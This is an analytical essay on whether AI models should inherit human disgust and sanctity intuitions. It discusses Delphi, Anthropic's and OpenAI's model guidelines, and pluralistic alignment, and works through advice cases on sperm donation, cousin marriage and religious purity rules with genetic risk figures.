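Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the researchers drew these from four existing datasets covering social norms, simple moral judgments, short moral stories, and biases such as racism and sexism. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, had supplied the judgments, and the researchers kept them unchanged.

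They then trained a language model with 11 billion parameters to predict the judgments. A user typed in an action and got back a short verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". Delphi could take some context into account. It classed killing a bear as wrong, even to please your child, but classed killing one to save your child as acceptable.

Delphi's approach reproduces human intuitions almost unchanged. One crowdworker may call an act wrong because it hurts somebody and another because it disgusts her, but the model receives the same label from both. Delphi would presumably have judged the dog case the way American crowdworkers tend to judge eating pets.

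People who checked Delphi's answers accepted up to 92.1 per cent of them, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3, a much larger model with no special training for the task. But these scores measure only agreement with the checkers. If the people who supplied the judgments and the people who checked the answers share a mistaken revulsion, a model that repeats it is marked correct. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about arithmetic in *Discerning What Matters*. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would also repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

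The comparison is a little unfair to Delphi, because nobody can disprove the verdict on the dog the way mathematicians can disprove the belief about division. Still, it shows why a high score isn't enough to decide whether a model should pass the verdict on.

### Delphi's failures

The researchers put Delphi online in October 2021, and users soon found offensive answers. In a mode that compared two phrases, it rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman, and being straight as more acceptable than being gay. The forced comparison exaggerates the problem, since Delphi had to rank one phrase above the other even when neither was a moral matter, but its rankings still matched old prejudices.

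The team added safeguards against racist and sexist statements and tested Delphi more systematically, asking whether some 200 kinds of people should have each of a set of rights taken from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Delphi failed to affirm the right in a little over 1 per cent of cases, with the worst results for groups such as the poor, the homeless and people from countries in conflict. The rate is low, but the test is easy, since few crowdworkers would openly deny anyone a basic right. The test also can't show whether disgust caused the failures, because people react to the homeless, for example, with fear and blame as well as disgust.

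Kilov and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that language models could reach "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets and still make basic moral errors that people rarely make. Rewording a case without changing its moral content reversed some verdicts.

### Can a model only describe?

Delphi's creators presented it as a descriptive model of people's moral judgments, not of moral truth, and warned users not to take its answers as advice. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) rejects that defence, arguing that even a perfectly representative collection of judgments would only be useful for describing what people think, whereas a system that issues new judgments creates and reinforces norms. The paper also points out that the Delphi team listed "judge" as the last of four stages for a "machine ethics system".

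The objection is convincing against the answers Delphi gave, because "It's wrong" is a claim about what the dog's owners ought not to have done. The objection would be much weaker against an answer such as "most American crowdworkers would call this wrong", which reports an opinion that the owners can accept or ignore.

Delphi's creators chose to counteract one kind of disapproval in the crowd's moral judgments by including a dataset that labels racist and sexist remarks as bad. They included nothing similar for disgust.

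The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, makes more modest claims. It describes Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgments of people in the United States, has limited cultural awareness and is prone to pervasive biases. The researchers now recommend hybrid systems, in which explicit moral principles correct what a model learns from examples. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed starting from people's judgments about cases, then adjusting both judgments and principles until they fit together.

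Rawls, though, wanted to set aside judgments that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. Whether judgments made in disgust should also be set aside is close to the question that divides Kass and Nussbaum, so borrowing Rawls's method doesn't answer it.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced a short list of principles for its Claude models with *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that it uses in training. The document expresses the hope that powerful models can "embody the best in humanity". Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts because it learned from human text, and thinks that some human-like qualities may be worth encouraging. It therefore wants Claude to inherit only some human traits, and it is difficult to decide which ones.

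Anthropic wants Claude to hold several moral views with suitable uncertainty rather than apply one fixed theory, and to correct its principles and intuitions in the light of each other, much as Rawls proposed. It also wants Claude's ethics to stay within what "deep strands of the human ethical tradition" would recognise. Many of those strands are religious and include extensive teachings about purity, so this wording leaves room for intuitions about sanctity.

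Anthropic also wants Claude to respect basic norms that most people share, and to treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with them as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however persuasive each step seems. This resembles Kass's view that a moral conviction can stand against an argument nobody has refuted. But Anthropic's examples are opposition to murder, lying, torture, exploitation and abuse, and support for things like care, fairness, decency and keeping commitments. None of these is about sanctity, except perhaps "decency", which is vague, and Anthropic gives no separate rule for disgust. A reader could argue that the ban on incest belongs on the list because it is as widely shared as the ban on lying, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it does, so either answer would be an inference.

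On questions where reasonable people disagree because their values differ, Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant. Claude should describe the main views fairly and usually keep its own opinion to itself. It should also avoid moralising when nobody asked, and lean towards letting people choose for themselves when a legal activity endangers only them.

Suppose the family is in a place where eating a dog is legal and asks Claude how long to cook the meat. Under these instructions, Claude should probably give the time and temperature, mention any risk of infection, and leave out its feelings about pets. If they ask whether the meal is wrong, it should probably explain why people disagree. The constitution therefore seems to support two of the three policies, discounting the intuition when the user wants cooking instructions and explaining it when the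 user asks about the ethics.

All this depends on the model's judgment about which features of a situation matter. Kilov and colleagues tested that ability in six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the first experiment, 590 people compared human and model answers to published moral vignettes. The models did as well as ordinary people or better, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer for each vignette. In the second, the researchers wrote new stories that mixed the morally relevant facts with many irrelevant ones, and several models were significantly worse than people at finding the relevant facts. Those models are now old, but a real request for advice resembles the second kind of story. A message about a dispute with a neighbour may mention a filthy kitchen that has no bearing on who is right.

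### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and revises it often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026, and a larger one followed on 29 October. Anthropic describes a character, while OpenAI mostly sets rules and ranks them. In the October 2025 version, nobody can override the highest rules, but a user can override the lowest, called guidelines, even implicitly (OpenAI, 2025). For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has allowed swearing.

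OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the October 2026 version, which has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Sanctity is not one of them. The closest provision is a new default on following relevant social norms, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) links to the value of care. Many purity rules are social norms, such as removing one's shoes before entering a mosque. But a model can follow a norm out of respect for other people without agreeing that breaking it is wrong, so the new default is weak evidence that OpenAI endorses sanctity.

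Earlier versions dealt with requests that offend people but harm nobody else, or break no law. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promised "intellectual freedom to explore, debate, and create" without arbitrary restrictions. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reported that a user could ask for help starting a tobacco company without getting an unprompted moral comment. The same would presumably apply to a request from the family with the dog.

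The same version required models to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, a rule Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A user could therefore also get the best case *against* eating the dog, including one based on the dignity of a companion animal.

OpenAI's August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The company didn't connect this with disgust, but it is relevant to projective disgust, which rests on false factual claims. If someone asks how to disinfect a cup after a guest with HIV drank from it, the model can correct their mistake about how the virus spreads without taking a position on sanctity.

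Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in substance to the old one. He mainly complains that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI treated instructions to be curious and to love humanity as matters of style and dropped them. The complaint about examples applies to purity violations, because a company can list care and agency as values without showing its model how to answer a man who thinks his brother has defiled the family home by eating the dog there.

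### Four targets for the same verdict

Neither company gives a formal account of whose moral views a model should express. Alignment researchers have proposed several. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, two of whom had worked on Delphi, distinguished three ways for a model to reflect people's disagreements. Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a more ambitious target in 2004. The table applies all four to the question of whether the family did wrong, assuming for illustration that 70 per cent of people say yes and 30 per cent say no.

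| Target | What a user would hear |
|---|---|
| The distribution of opinion | "Yes" in 70 per cent of conversations and "no" in 30 per cent |
| The range of reasonable views | Some people think it betrays an animal that was part of the family. Others see no difference between this and eating any other animal that died by accident. |
| The views of a community | "Yes" for a user in a town where nobody eats dogs, "no" for one in a town where many people do |
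| What people would want on reflection | Whichever answer people would converge on if they knew and understood more, or no answer if they would not converge |

Matching the distribution suits a researcher who wants to simulate an opinion poll. It makes little sense for advice, because the same family could ask twice and get opposite verdicts. Training also tends to push models away from it. If a developer scores a model by how often it agrees with a randomly chosen person, the model in this example does best by always saying "yes", which scores 70 per cent. Matching the distribution scores only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent. Rewarding agreement therefore tends to remove minority views, even if the training data contained them in the right proportions. Sorensen and colleagues found that standard post-training can make models match the spread of human opinion less well than before.

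Presenting the range of views comes closest to the policy of explaining, and to what Anthropic and OpenAI ask for on contested questions, but somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable. Suppose a user's grandmother says the meal has polluted the house and the rooms need a ritual cleansing. A secular developer might leave her view out as superstition, though millions of people would find it more natural than an argument about the moral equality of animals. If the developer includes it, the same reasoning may seem to justify including a neighbour's view that a leatherworker's visit pollutes a house. The developer could exclude the neighbour's view because it degrades a person and the grandmother's doesn't, but that distinction appeals to equality, so it isn't neutral between all moral outlooks.

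Disgust at food varies a great deal from place to place, and a model that adapts to each community respects that variation. But communities disagree internally. In a village with caste rules, a model that adopted "the local view" would adopt the view of the people at the top. The model would also have to guess which community a user belongs to, and a user with an Indian surname may be a Brahmin vegetarian, a Christian or an atheist who eats beef. OpenAI limits this kind of adaptation. It said in the 2025 document that localisation in products such as ChatGPT should never override any principle above the level of a guideline, except to comply with the law. Mowshowitz reports that the new version leaves the section containing this commitment unchanged.

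### What would people want on reflection?

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a future superintelligent system, not for a chatbot. The system would work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be slow to conclude that people want something and alert to signs that they don't.

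If people knew whether the dog meat was safe and where their disgust came from, some would probably drop their objection to eating it. Others might object more firmly, having decided that the real wrong was to treat a companion as food. If they still disagreed, the system would have no shared wish to act on, so the method may well give no answer on disputed purity violations.

Coherent extrapolated volition has a further problem with disgust, because the result depends on which changes to a person count as improvements. Someone who has trained herself to feel no disgust at corpses may be seeing more clearly, or she may have grown numb, as Kass would say. Yudkowsky's answer is that people's own wishes should also govern how the system extrapolates. But a devout person may wish to become more sensitive to impurity and a secular person less so, and they would then end up further apart than they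 began.

OpenAI has adopted a small part of this idea and rejected the rest. In passages of the new Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. For instance, a model can tell a user that they might regret sending an angry email. But OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may not treat its prediction of what a user would conclude as the user's decision.

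This rule is sensible for disgust. If a woman says that her brother's meal revolts her and that she never wants to eat at his house again, a model can tell her that the kitchen is safe once he has cleaned it, and ask whether she minds the meat or the disrespect to the dog. It shouldn't conclude that she would forgive him if she were better informed and write a reconciliation letter without being asked.

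### Starting from evolved values

Some writers on alignment would rather start with biology. They argue that "human values" is too vague a target for a machine, and that evolutionary psychology can make it precise. They propose aligning AI with the emotional and mental traits that nearly all people share through inheritance. Scientists can study these traits with ordinary methods, without first settling what is truly right, and the definition is neutral where people differ.

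People seem to share only the capacity for disgust and a few of its triggers, while culture supplies many of its objects, so disgust is a weaker candidate for inclusion than it looks. Advocates of the proposal make a similar point about snakes, arguing that people are born ready to learn quickly which species to fear, rather than already afraid of particular ones. If disgust works the same way, the shared part doesn't settle whether eating dogs is wrong, and a model that relied only on that part would have no basis for judging most of the cases people argue about.

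Critics reply that evolution also equipped people for ambition, dominance and hostility to outsiders, and that nobody should want a powerful machine to inherit those. Developers would have to choose among evolved values on some basis other than their having evolved. Advocates answer that humans also inherited the ability to reflect on their values and change them. That is plausible, but the choice would then depend on reflection, with all the difficulties that Yudkowsky's proposal faces.

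An AI system can also take a value into account without holding it. One that plans parks has to account for people liking flowers, but it doesn't need to like flowers itself. Similarly, a model can predict that most guests would be horrified to learn what was in the stew, and advise the family to tell them before they eat, without being horrified or calling the family wicked.

### Who imposes on whom?

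The strongest argument for letting models inherit intuitions about sanctity is about power. OpenAI says its systems interact with hundreds of millions of people. Many of those people believe that the body, the dead or certain animals deserve a respect that has nothing to do with harm. If a company trains its models to weigh only harm, fairness and honesty, it takes a side against them in an unsettled philosophical dispute. It does so in private conversations and without a vote, and users can't easily notice a consideration that an answer leaves out. The models Kirgis studied already rated moral violations more like American liberals than conservatives.

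The companies recognise the danger. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company does not wish to adjudicate morality at a very broad level, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) states that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. For *Collective alignment*, OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and changed some of it where they didn't. This is better than not consulting the public, but broad agreement among 1,000 people is compatible with strong objections from a religious minority, and a survey shows what people think about sanctity only if it includes cases that involve it.

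Outside critics have started to ask who chooses the values that AI systems inherit. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, introduced readers of the conservative Washington Free Beacon to the ethicists who shape Claude's "conscience". The remark in the headline raises a difficulty for filtering out intuitions about sanctity. A developer who thinks there are moral facts can say that the filter removes errors, but if there are no moral facts, it only replaces some people's outlook with other people's.

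The loss could also be hard to reverse. Midgley thought disgust sometimes contains a worry people have not yet put into words. If models stop expressing such worries, and people come to rely on models when they write and argue, later generations may have less material to help them put those worries into words.

The case for filtering also starts from the premise that no choice is neutral. A model that reproduces disgust imposes an outlook too, often on people who aren't using it. When Delphi ranked being straight above being gay, its users could close the page, but that wouldn't have helped a gay teenager whose parents took the answer seriously. Someone who believes in sanctity can also tell the model so and ask for advice on that basis, while a person whom others find disgusting usually isn't in the conversation to object.

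Defenders of filtering can also argue that the disapproval in human text is a poor sample of considered moral belief, because it includes gossip, insults and jokes along with sermons and philosophy. A model that learns from all of it will learn contempt for fat people and drug addicts the same way it learns reverence for the dead, and no label in the data separates the two. Rabbis and imams don't treat every feeling of disgust as a moral insight either. Their traditions have long debated which things are unclean, for whom, and what to do about it.

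This reply is a good argument against reproducing disgust, but it only partly answers the believer's complaint, because a developer might filter out two different things. One is the habit of treating revulsion as a moral verdict. Removing it takes little from the believer, since a Muslim's objection to pork doesn't depend on whether crowdworkers find it disgusting. The other is the idea that something can be wrong because it degrades or defiles. A model without that idea could not explain to the family why their neighbour, who doesn't fear infection and knows the dog felt nothing, still thinks they should have buried it. Developers have good reason to remove the habit, but if they also removed the idea, the critics' accusation would be correct.

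A company may do either without meaning to. When people compare two answers about the dog and prefer the one that treats the neighbour's objection as a joke, training makes that attitude more common, whatever the company has written about respect for different traditions. Neither Anthropic's values nor OpenAI's five include guidance on sanctity for the people making that comparison. An explicit rule with a few difficult examples would at least give believers and their critics a stated position to dispute.

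## Sperm donation and marriage between relatives: advice where incest comes to mind

A 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that his son can't produce sperm. The son and his wife want a child with a family resemblance and have asked him to donate sperm for insemination at a clinic. He asks whether it would be wrong to agree.

The plan involves no sex between relatives, and the egg and sperm would come from people who are not related by blood. Many people will still think of incest, because a man would be having a child with his son's wife. The plan is odd because the donor would be the genetic father of a child who calls him grandfather, and his son would bring up his own half-brother or half-sister.

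### A test built on a misleading resemblance

Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, use a case like this in a paper published in *Nature* in February 2026. They think a competent model might discuss what it would mean socially for one man to be both father and grandfather to a child, but should not object that the plan is incest, because the resemblance is superficial. Joshua May, the philosopher who reviewed the hypnosis experiments, is a co-author. People can also get the family relationships in this example wrong. His university's magazine, UAB Reporter (2026), describes it as "a father becoming his own half-brother", when he actually becomes his child's half-brother.

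The paper distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know about their language from how they use it. When a person repeatedly gives sensible moral advice, we usually infer that they understand the subject. The inference is weaker for a language model because it may be reproducing something it read. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

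Familiar questions can't distinguish the two. A model asked about Julie and Mark has probably read hundreds of discussions of them, so a thoughtful answer shows little. The sperm donor case is a better test because its wording suggests incest but its facts don't. To build such a test, a researcher starts with a familiar wrong and separates what makes it wrong from what merely tends to come with it. Incest between a father and daughter is wrong for reasons such as abuse of a parent's power and the risk of inherited disease, while a pregnancy within the family and awkward family gatherings merely tend to come with it. The researcher then writes a case that has these accompanying features but none of the reasons, and a model that matches patterns will still object to it as incest.

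A model could get one answer right by luck, so the researcher should also change the details. The answer should change completely if the son's wife turns out to be a daughter whom the donor gave up for adoption, but not if the clinic moves the appointment from Monday to Tuesday. The researcher should vary the wording and format too. UAB Reporter quotes the paper on a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply.

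*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports an encouraging result. Eight models picked out the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, before and after the researchers made irrelevant changes. The models often listed more or fewer features after a change, but the content stayed much the same. The sperm donor case requires more than stability, though, because a model that objected to incest in every version of the case would be stable but wrong each time. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), researchers can also look inside smaller models and trace some causes, but not yet well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on the right considerations.

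The test also assumes a view of what is relevant that a user might dispute. Leviticus forbids a man to have sex with his son's wife, so some religious readers regard her as a daughter for the purposes of incest, though she is no blood relation. They could still accept the donation, since it involves no sex, but a model that mentioned the prohibition to an observant Jew would not be confused. A model can also bring up incest to dismiss it. "Some of your relatives may call this incest, and it isn't" could be the most helpful sentence in the reply, but a careless grader who searched for the word "incest" would mark it as a failure.

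### What the donor should hear about

A model that focuses on incest is likely to miss more ordinary problems. One is the donor's age. Sperm from older men carries more new mutations, and many clinics would turn down an unrelated 58-year-old donor for that reason. Another is pressure, since the son may feel unable to refuse his father's offer, or the father his son's request. The wife will carry the pregnancy, but she appears in the message only as half of a couple, so somebody should ask for her view separately.

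The family also has to decide what to tell the child and what to call one another. In *If Marc is Suzanne's father*, Cutas, Smajdor and colleagues (2024) gave people stories about Marc, who can't produce sperm and has a child, Suzanne, with his partner through a donor. The donor is a stranger in one version and Marc's younger brother in another. Some respondents called Marc Suzanne's father but did not accept that she was therefore his child. If outsiders disagree about such basic words, the donor and his son may also have different assumptions about who will have a say in the child's upbringing.

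None of this makes the donation wrong. The ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine accepts donation from a parent to an adult child in limited circumstances, with counselling for everyone involved. It opposes arrangements that would combine the egg and sperm of close relatives.

### The wife's brother

*Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite mistake. In one test, an infertile couple wanted to use sperm from the wife's brother. If the egg was hers, the child's genetic parents would be brother and sister. One of the best-performing models in the study missed this entirely and encouraged the couple.

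The researchers had taken 168 articles from Chinese law and regulations on assisted reproduction and used another model to turn them into questions. Each open-ended question had to hide a violation inside a realistic story, told by someone such as a patient, a donor or a nurse. *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics* (2026) describes the same method. In one of its examples, a sperm bank's archivist registers a donor from his citizenship certificate without checking his original nationality.

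Two ethicists removed faulty questions, leaving 986, of which 906 were open-ended and 80 multiple-choice. Eight models answered them between July and September 2025. An automated scorer marked an open-ended answer as unsafe if it contradicted the facts or the Chinese rules, encouraged something illegal or dangerous, or left out a necessary warning. The table shows the results for five of the models.

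| Model | Correct on multiple-choice questions | Unsafe open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 70.0% | 3.75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.25% | 4.75% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.2% | 12.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 17.88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 22.5% | 29.91% |

The scorer agreed with people about 90 per cent of the time on one of the two safety criteria and 88 per cent on the other. Its errors could outnumber the best models' unsafe answers, so the order of the top two means little, but the gap between the top and bottom models is too large for these errors to explain. "Unsafe" here also includes breaking rules that apply only in China, such as the limit of five women per sperm donor, so foreign models may have done worse than they would have under their own countries' rules. All eight models are now well behind the best available.

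### Missing intuition or missing knowledge?

Xu and colleagues think the model probably made its mistake about the brother because models have no lived experience or moral sentiment. A person would recoil from the request before working out what was wrong with it, but the model lacks that reaction. If they are right, developers have a reason to want models to inherit something like disgust.

Their own results make this doubtful as a general explanation. None of the eight models has lived experience, yet the worst gave unsafe advice eight times as often as the best. The models in the table with better knowledge of the rules also tended to give safer advice, which suggests that knowledge matters more. Xu and colleagues' second example of reasoning alien to people may also reflect poor knowledge of the rules. Several models failed to select the fertilisation of a horse's egg with human sperm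 as an "explicitly prohibited" procedure, although they had selected milder ones. The question tests knowledge of what the rules state, so a person who had memorised them badly could make the same error.

Ignorance doesn't explain the advice about the brother well either. Any model this capable can state that a wife and her brother are siblings and that siblings shouldn't have children together. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues report that models which failed to cite a regulation in their advice could recite it when asked directly. The model could probably have stated the facts about the brother too, but didn't connect them when giving advice.

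The model may have mistaken this request for a more familiar one. Couples quite often ask the *husband's* brother to donate, as in the story about Marc, because the child will then share some of the husband's genes. A model trained on many stories about such couples may respond to the words "infertile", "brother" and "donor" with the warm reply that usually follows them. If so, it made the same kind of mistake as a model that treats the father's donation as incest, which is to respond to what a request resembles without working out whose sperm would fertilize whose egg.

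Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, found a similar weakness in tests of fairness. They gave models moral dilemmas about people from different demographic groups and either named the group or left the model to infer it. Harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points when the group was not named, even when the model inferred it correctly. So a model can infer a fact and still not act on it as it would if the fact were stated. In the brother's case, the couple had no reason to use the word "incest" and never did.

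A researcher could separate the explanations by asking the model how the people who supply the egg and the sperm are related, and then whether siblings may have a child together. If the model can't answer the first question, it lacks the knowledge. If it answers "siblings" but then approves of siblings having a child, it is missing the common intuition. If it gets both right and still congratulated the couple, it needs to check such facts before it gives advice, and a feeling of revulsion is only one way to make it check.

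Revulsion would also sometimes lead a model to the wrong answer. Suppose the wife has no usable eggs and the couple already has an egg from an unrelated donor. Using her brother's sperm would then give her a genetic link to the child, who would be her niece or nephew by blood, and the egg and sperm would come from unrelated people. Some clinics would still refuse because of how it looks. A model that relied on disgust at the mention of "the wife's brother" would also reject the plan, without checking whose egg would be used.

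### May first cousins marry?

The second request resembles incest more closely. A 29-year-old woman writes: "My cousin and I want to get married. Our mothers are sisters. His parents are delighted and my friends are disgusted. Is it wrong?" The two are blood relatives, they will presumably have sex, and any children they have may be harmed.

The added health risk to the children of first cousins comes mainly from recessive disorders, which affect only people who inherit a faulty copy of the same gene from both parents. Most of us carry a few faulty copies without knowing it, and relatives are more likely to carry the same ones because they may have inherited them from the same ancestor. For a particular copy of a gene in a shared grandparent to reach the cousins' child from both sides, it has to be passed on three times down each side of the family. Each of those six steps has a one-in-two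 chance, so the chance of all six is 1/64. The two shared grandparents have four copies of the gene between them, so the chance that the child inherits the same copy twice is 4/64, or 1/16.

Call this chance *F*, and let *q* be the share of copies in the population that are faulty. A child who gets the same copy twice is affected with probability *q*. Otherwise the two copies are independent, and both are faulty with probability *q*². The risk is therefore *Fq* + (1 − *F*)*q*². The table assumes that one copy in 100 is faulty.

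| Who supplies the egg and the sperm | *F* | Affected children per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated people, including a man and his son's wife | 0 | 1 |
| First cousins | 1/16 | 7 |
| First cousins in a family where cousins also married in the previous generation | 7/64 | 12 |
| Brother and sister | 1/4 | 26 |

In the third row, two siblings each married a first cousin on the same side of the family, and a child of one couple then marries a child of the other. This last couple is related by several routes, so what looks like an ordinary marriage between first cousins can carry nearly twice the usual risk.

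A sevenfold increase in these disorders raises the overall risk of a birth defect by much less, because each disorder is rare and most birth defects have other causes. The National Society of Genetic Counselors in the United States estimated in 2002 that children of first cousins have an added risk of a serious birth defect of about 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points, on top of a background risk of 3 to 4 per cent, for a total of roughly 5 to 7 per cent. If the added risk grows in proportion to *F*, it would be about 3 to 5 points for the family in the third row. The Born in Bradford study, which followed more than 11,000 babies in a northern English city, found that marriage between relatives doubled the risk, from about 3 to 6 per cent. Many of those families came from parts of Pakistan where cousins have married for generations.

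So 93 to 95 of every 100 children of first cousins have no serious birth defect. The Bradford researchers also found that the risk for babies of white British mothers doubled, from about 2 to 4 per cent, if the mother was over 34. Few people think it is immoral for a 36-year-old woman to have a baby. Someone who condemns cousins for having children because of the risk should either condemn her too or explain why her case is different.

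### Law and custom

Laws on cousin marriage differ between countries, and some are changing. It is legal in most of the Middle East and South Asia and in much of Europe, and illegal in China and about half of the American states. Sweden's ban took effect on 1 July 2026, according to *İsveç'te resmen yasaklandı* (Yılmaz, 2026), a Turkish article about the genetic dangers. The Swedish government argued for the ban mainly to protect people from families who force or pressure them into marrying relatives. In August, The Telegraph's *Labour opens door to banning cousin marriage* (2026) reported that Britain's justice ministry had acknowledged "serious concerns" about the practice.

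Some rules follow the genetic risk closely. Arizona, for instance, lets first cousins marry if both are at least 65. Other rules ignore it. Many Hindus in southern India approve of a marriage between the children of a brother and a sister but treat the children of two sisters as siblings, who must not marry, even though the genetic relationship is the same. The 29-year-old woman would break that rule by marrying her cousin, because their mothers are sisters. Muslims have traditionally allowed both kinds of marriage, and the Catholic Church requires a dispensation for either.

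Her friends' disgust may therefore have more to do with where they grew up than with her engagement. They may also be imagining marrying their own cousins, whom they have known since childhood, and the aversion Westermarck described could then add to their disgust.

### Three answers for the cousins

A model that reproduces the friends' disgust might reply: "Yes, it's wrong. He's family, and sleeping with family is incest. Your friends are trying to protect you, and your children would suffer for it." The only true part is that the children's risk is higher, and the reply presents a risk of a few percentage points as a certainty. It gives her no advice she can act on. It might even increase the danger, because a woman who feels ashamed may not tell her midwife that the father is her cousin. It also insults her fiancé's parents, and it would insult her more if her own parents were cousins,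 since it would imply that she should not have been born.

A model that discounts disgust might say:

"No. You are both adults, and it's for the two of you to decide. It's worth checking that the law allows it where you live. If you want children, I'd suggest seeing a genetic counsellor first. About 5 to 7 in 100 babies of first cousins have a serious birth defect, compared with 3 or 4 in 100 otherwise, and the figure can be higher if cousins have often married in your family. A blood test can show whether you both carry certain disorders."

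This answer is nearly all true and is the most useful of the three. It treats the disgust as irrelevant but still mentions the risk. A Hindu grandmother in Chennai could still reject the "no" without making any mistake about genetics. The answer also ignores the friends the woman mentioned. A developer would have to watch for a cruder version, such as "Love is love, congratulations!", which is kind but leaves out the risk of birth defects, the fact she most needs. People who write about cousin marriage tend to mention the disgust and the birth defects together, so training a model to drop the first could easily make it drop the second.

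The third model explains:

"Many people where you live find marriage between cousins disgusting, perhaps because they picture the cousins they grew up with. Elsewhere it's ordinary, and some families prefer it. Your children would have a somewhat higher risk of birth defects, though most children of cousins are healthy. Relatives can also make it hard to refuse a marriage or leave one. One advantage is that you know each other and each other's families well."

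This answer helps with the friends and raises the question of pressure, which the second answer missed. Its remark about where the disgust comes from is a guess, and the model rightly says "perhaps". "Somewhat higher" is too vague for a couple deciding whether to see a counsellor. Unlike the other two, this answer can also offend, because a woman from a family where cousins usually marry may not want a chatbot to tell her that other people find her parents' marriage disgusting. This woman raised the subject herself, so she is unlikely to mind, but a model shouldn't bring up other people's disgust with someone who only asks which documents the registry office needs.

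The best reply to her would add two sentences from the third answer to the second, one about her friends and one about whether both partners feel free to say no. In Lahore, the sentence about friends might be pointless and the one about pressure more important. UAB Reporter writes that Haas and colleagues see a possible need for culture-specific tests of moral competence, and cousin marriage shows why. Every version of such a test should use the same genetic figures, but the advice about families should vary.

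### What to check when incest comes to mind

Incest is usually wrong for reasons that people can state, even if they don't rely on those reasons when they judge it. So when a case brings incest to mind, a model can treat that as a reason to ask questions. Are the people who supply the egg and the sperm related, and how closely? Does one of them depend on the other, or is one of them a child? Will the family's roles still make sense to a child who grows up in it?

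The first question is whether the relationship raises a child's risk of genetic disease. For the 58-year-old man it doesn't, so the conversation moves on to his age, his daughter-in-law's wishes and what the child will know. The risk rules out the wife's brother if the egg is hers, however supportive the family is. The cousins can be given an estimate of the risk, which they can weigh against how much they want children of their own. If they were both 70, the estimate would no longer matter, and any disgust their friends still felt would need another justification.

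A question such as whose egg the clinic will use adds only one message if the request turns out not to involve incest. If the model instead refused every request that resembled incest, it could wrongly keep a couple from having a child or marrying.

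## A believer's purity rule and a parent's revulsion: advice on sanctity

In the sperm donation and cousin marriage cases, the danger was that a model's answer would reflect a reaction to incest that didn't fit the facts. In other requests, the reaction comes from the person asking.

An Orthodox Jewish man writes to a chatbot: "My grandmother died last night. I'm a kohen. How can I take part in her funeral without breaking the rules?" A kohen is a man descended, by tradition, from the priests of the ancient Temple. Leviticus forbids priests to become impure through contact with the dead, except for their closest relatives, who don't include grandmothers. Observant kohanim also avoid being under the same roof as a body, because in Jewish law its impurity fills the space under the roof.

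A mother writes: "My son is marrying his boyfriend in June. I feel sick when I see them hold hands. My husband thinks we should stay away from the wedding. Should we?"

Although psychologists would class both cases as matters of sanctity, the grandson wants help keeping a rule for his own conduct, while the mother wants to know whether to act on her reaction to two other people.

The grandson may feel no disgust and may long to sit beside the coffin, staying outside only because of the rule. Religious rules about the dead can even require acts that other people find disgusting. A Muslim woman whose mother has died may want to wash the body herself, with other women, then wrap it in a plain shroud and bury it as soon as possible. Many people in secular countries would recoil from this and leave it to an undertaker. A model that relied on their disgust would discourage her from doing what she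 considers a last duty to her mother.

### The ethic of divinity

Richard Shweder, the anthropologist who interviewed Brahmins about the son who eats chicken, sorts moral reasons into three ethics. In the ethic of autonomy, a person is an individual with needs and rights, and moral reasons concern harm, fairness and freedom. In the ethic of community, a person is a member of a family or nation, with duties that come with that role. In the ethic of divinity, a person is a spiritual being who can become purer or more degraded, and moral reasons concern sacred law, the soul and holiness. People mix these ethics, so the grandson might travel to the funeral because his family needs him but stay outside because God commands it.

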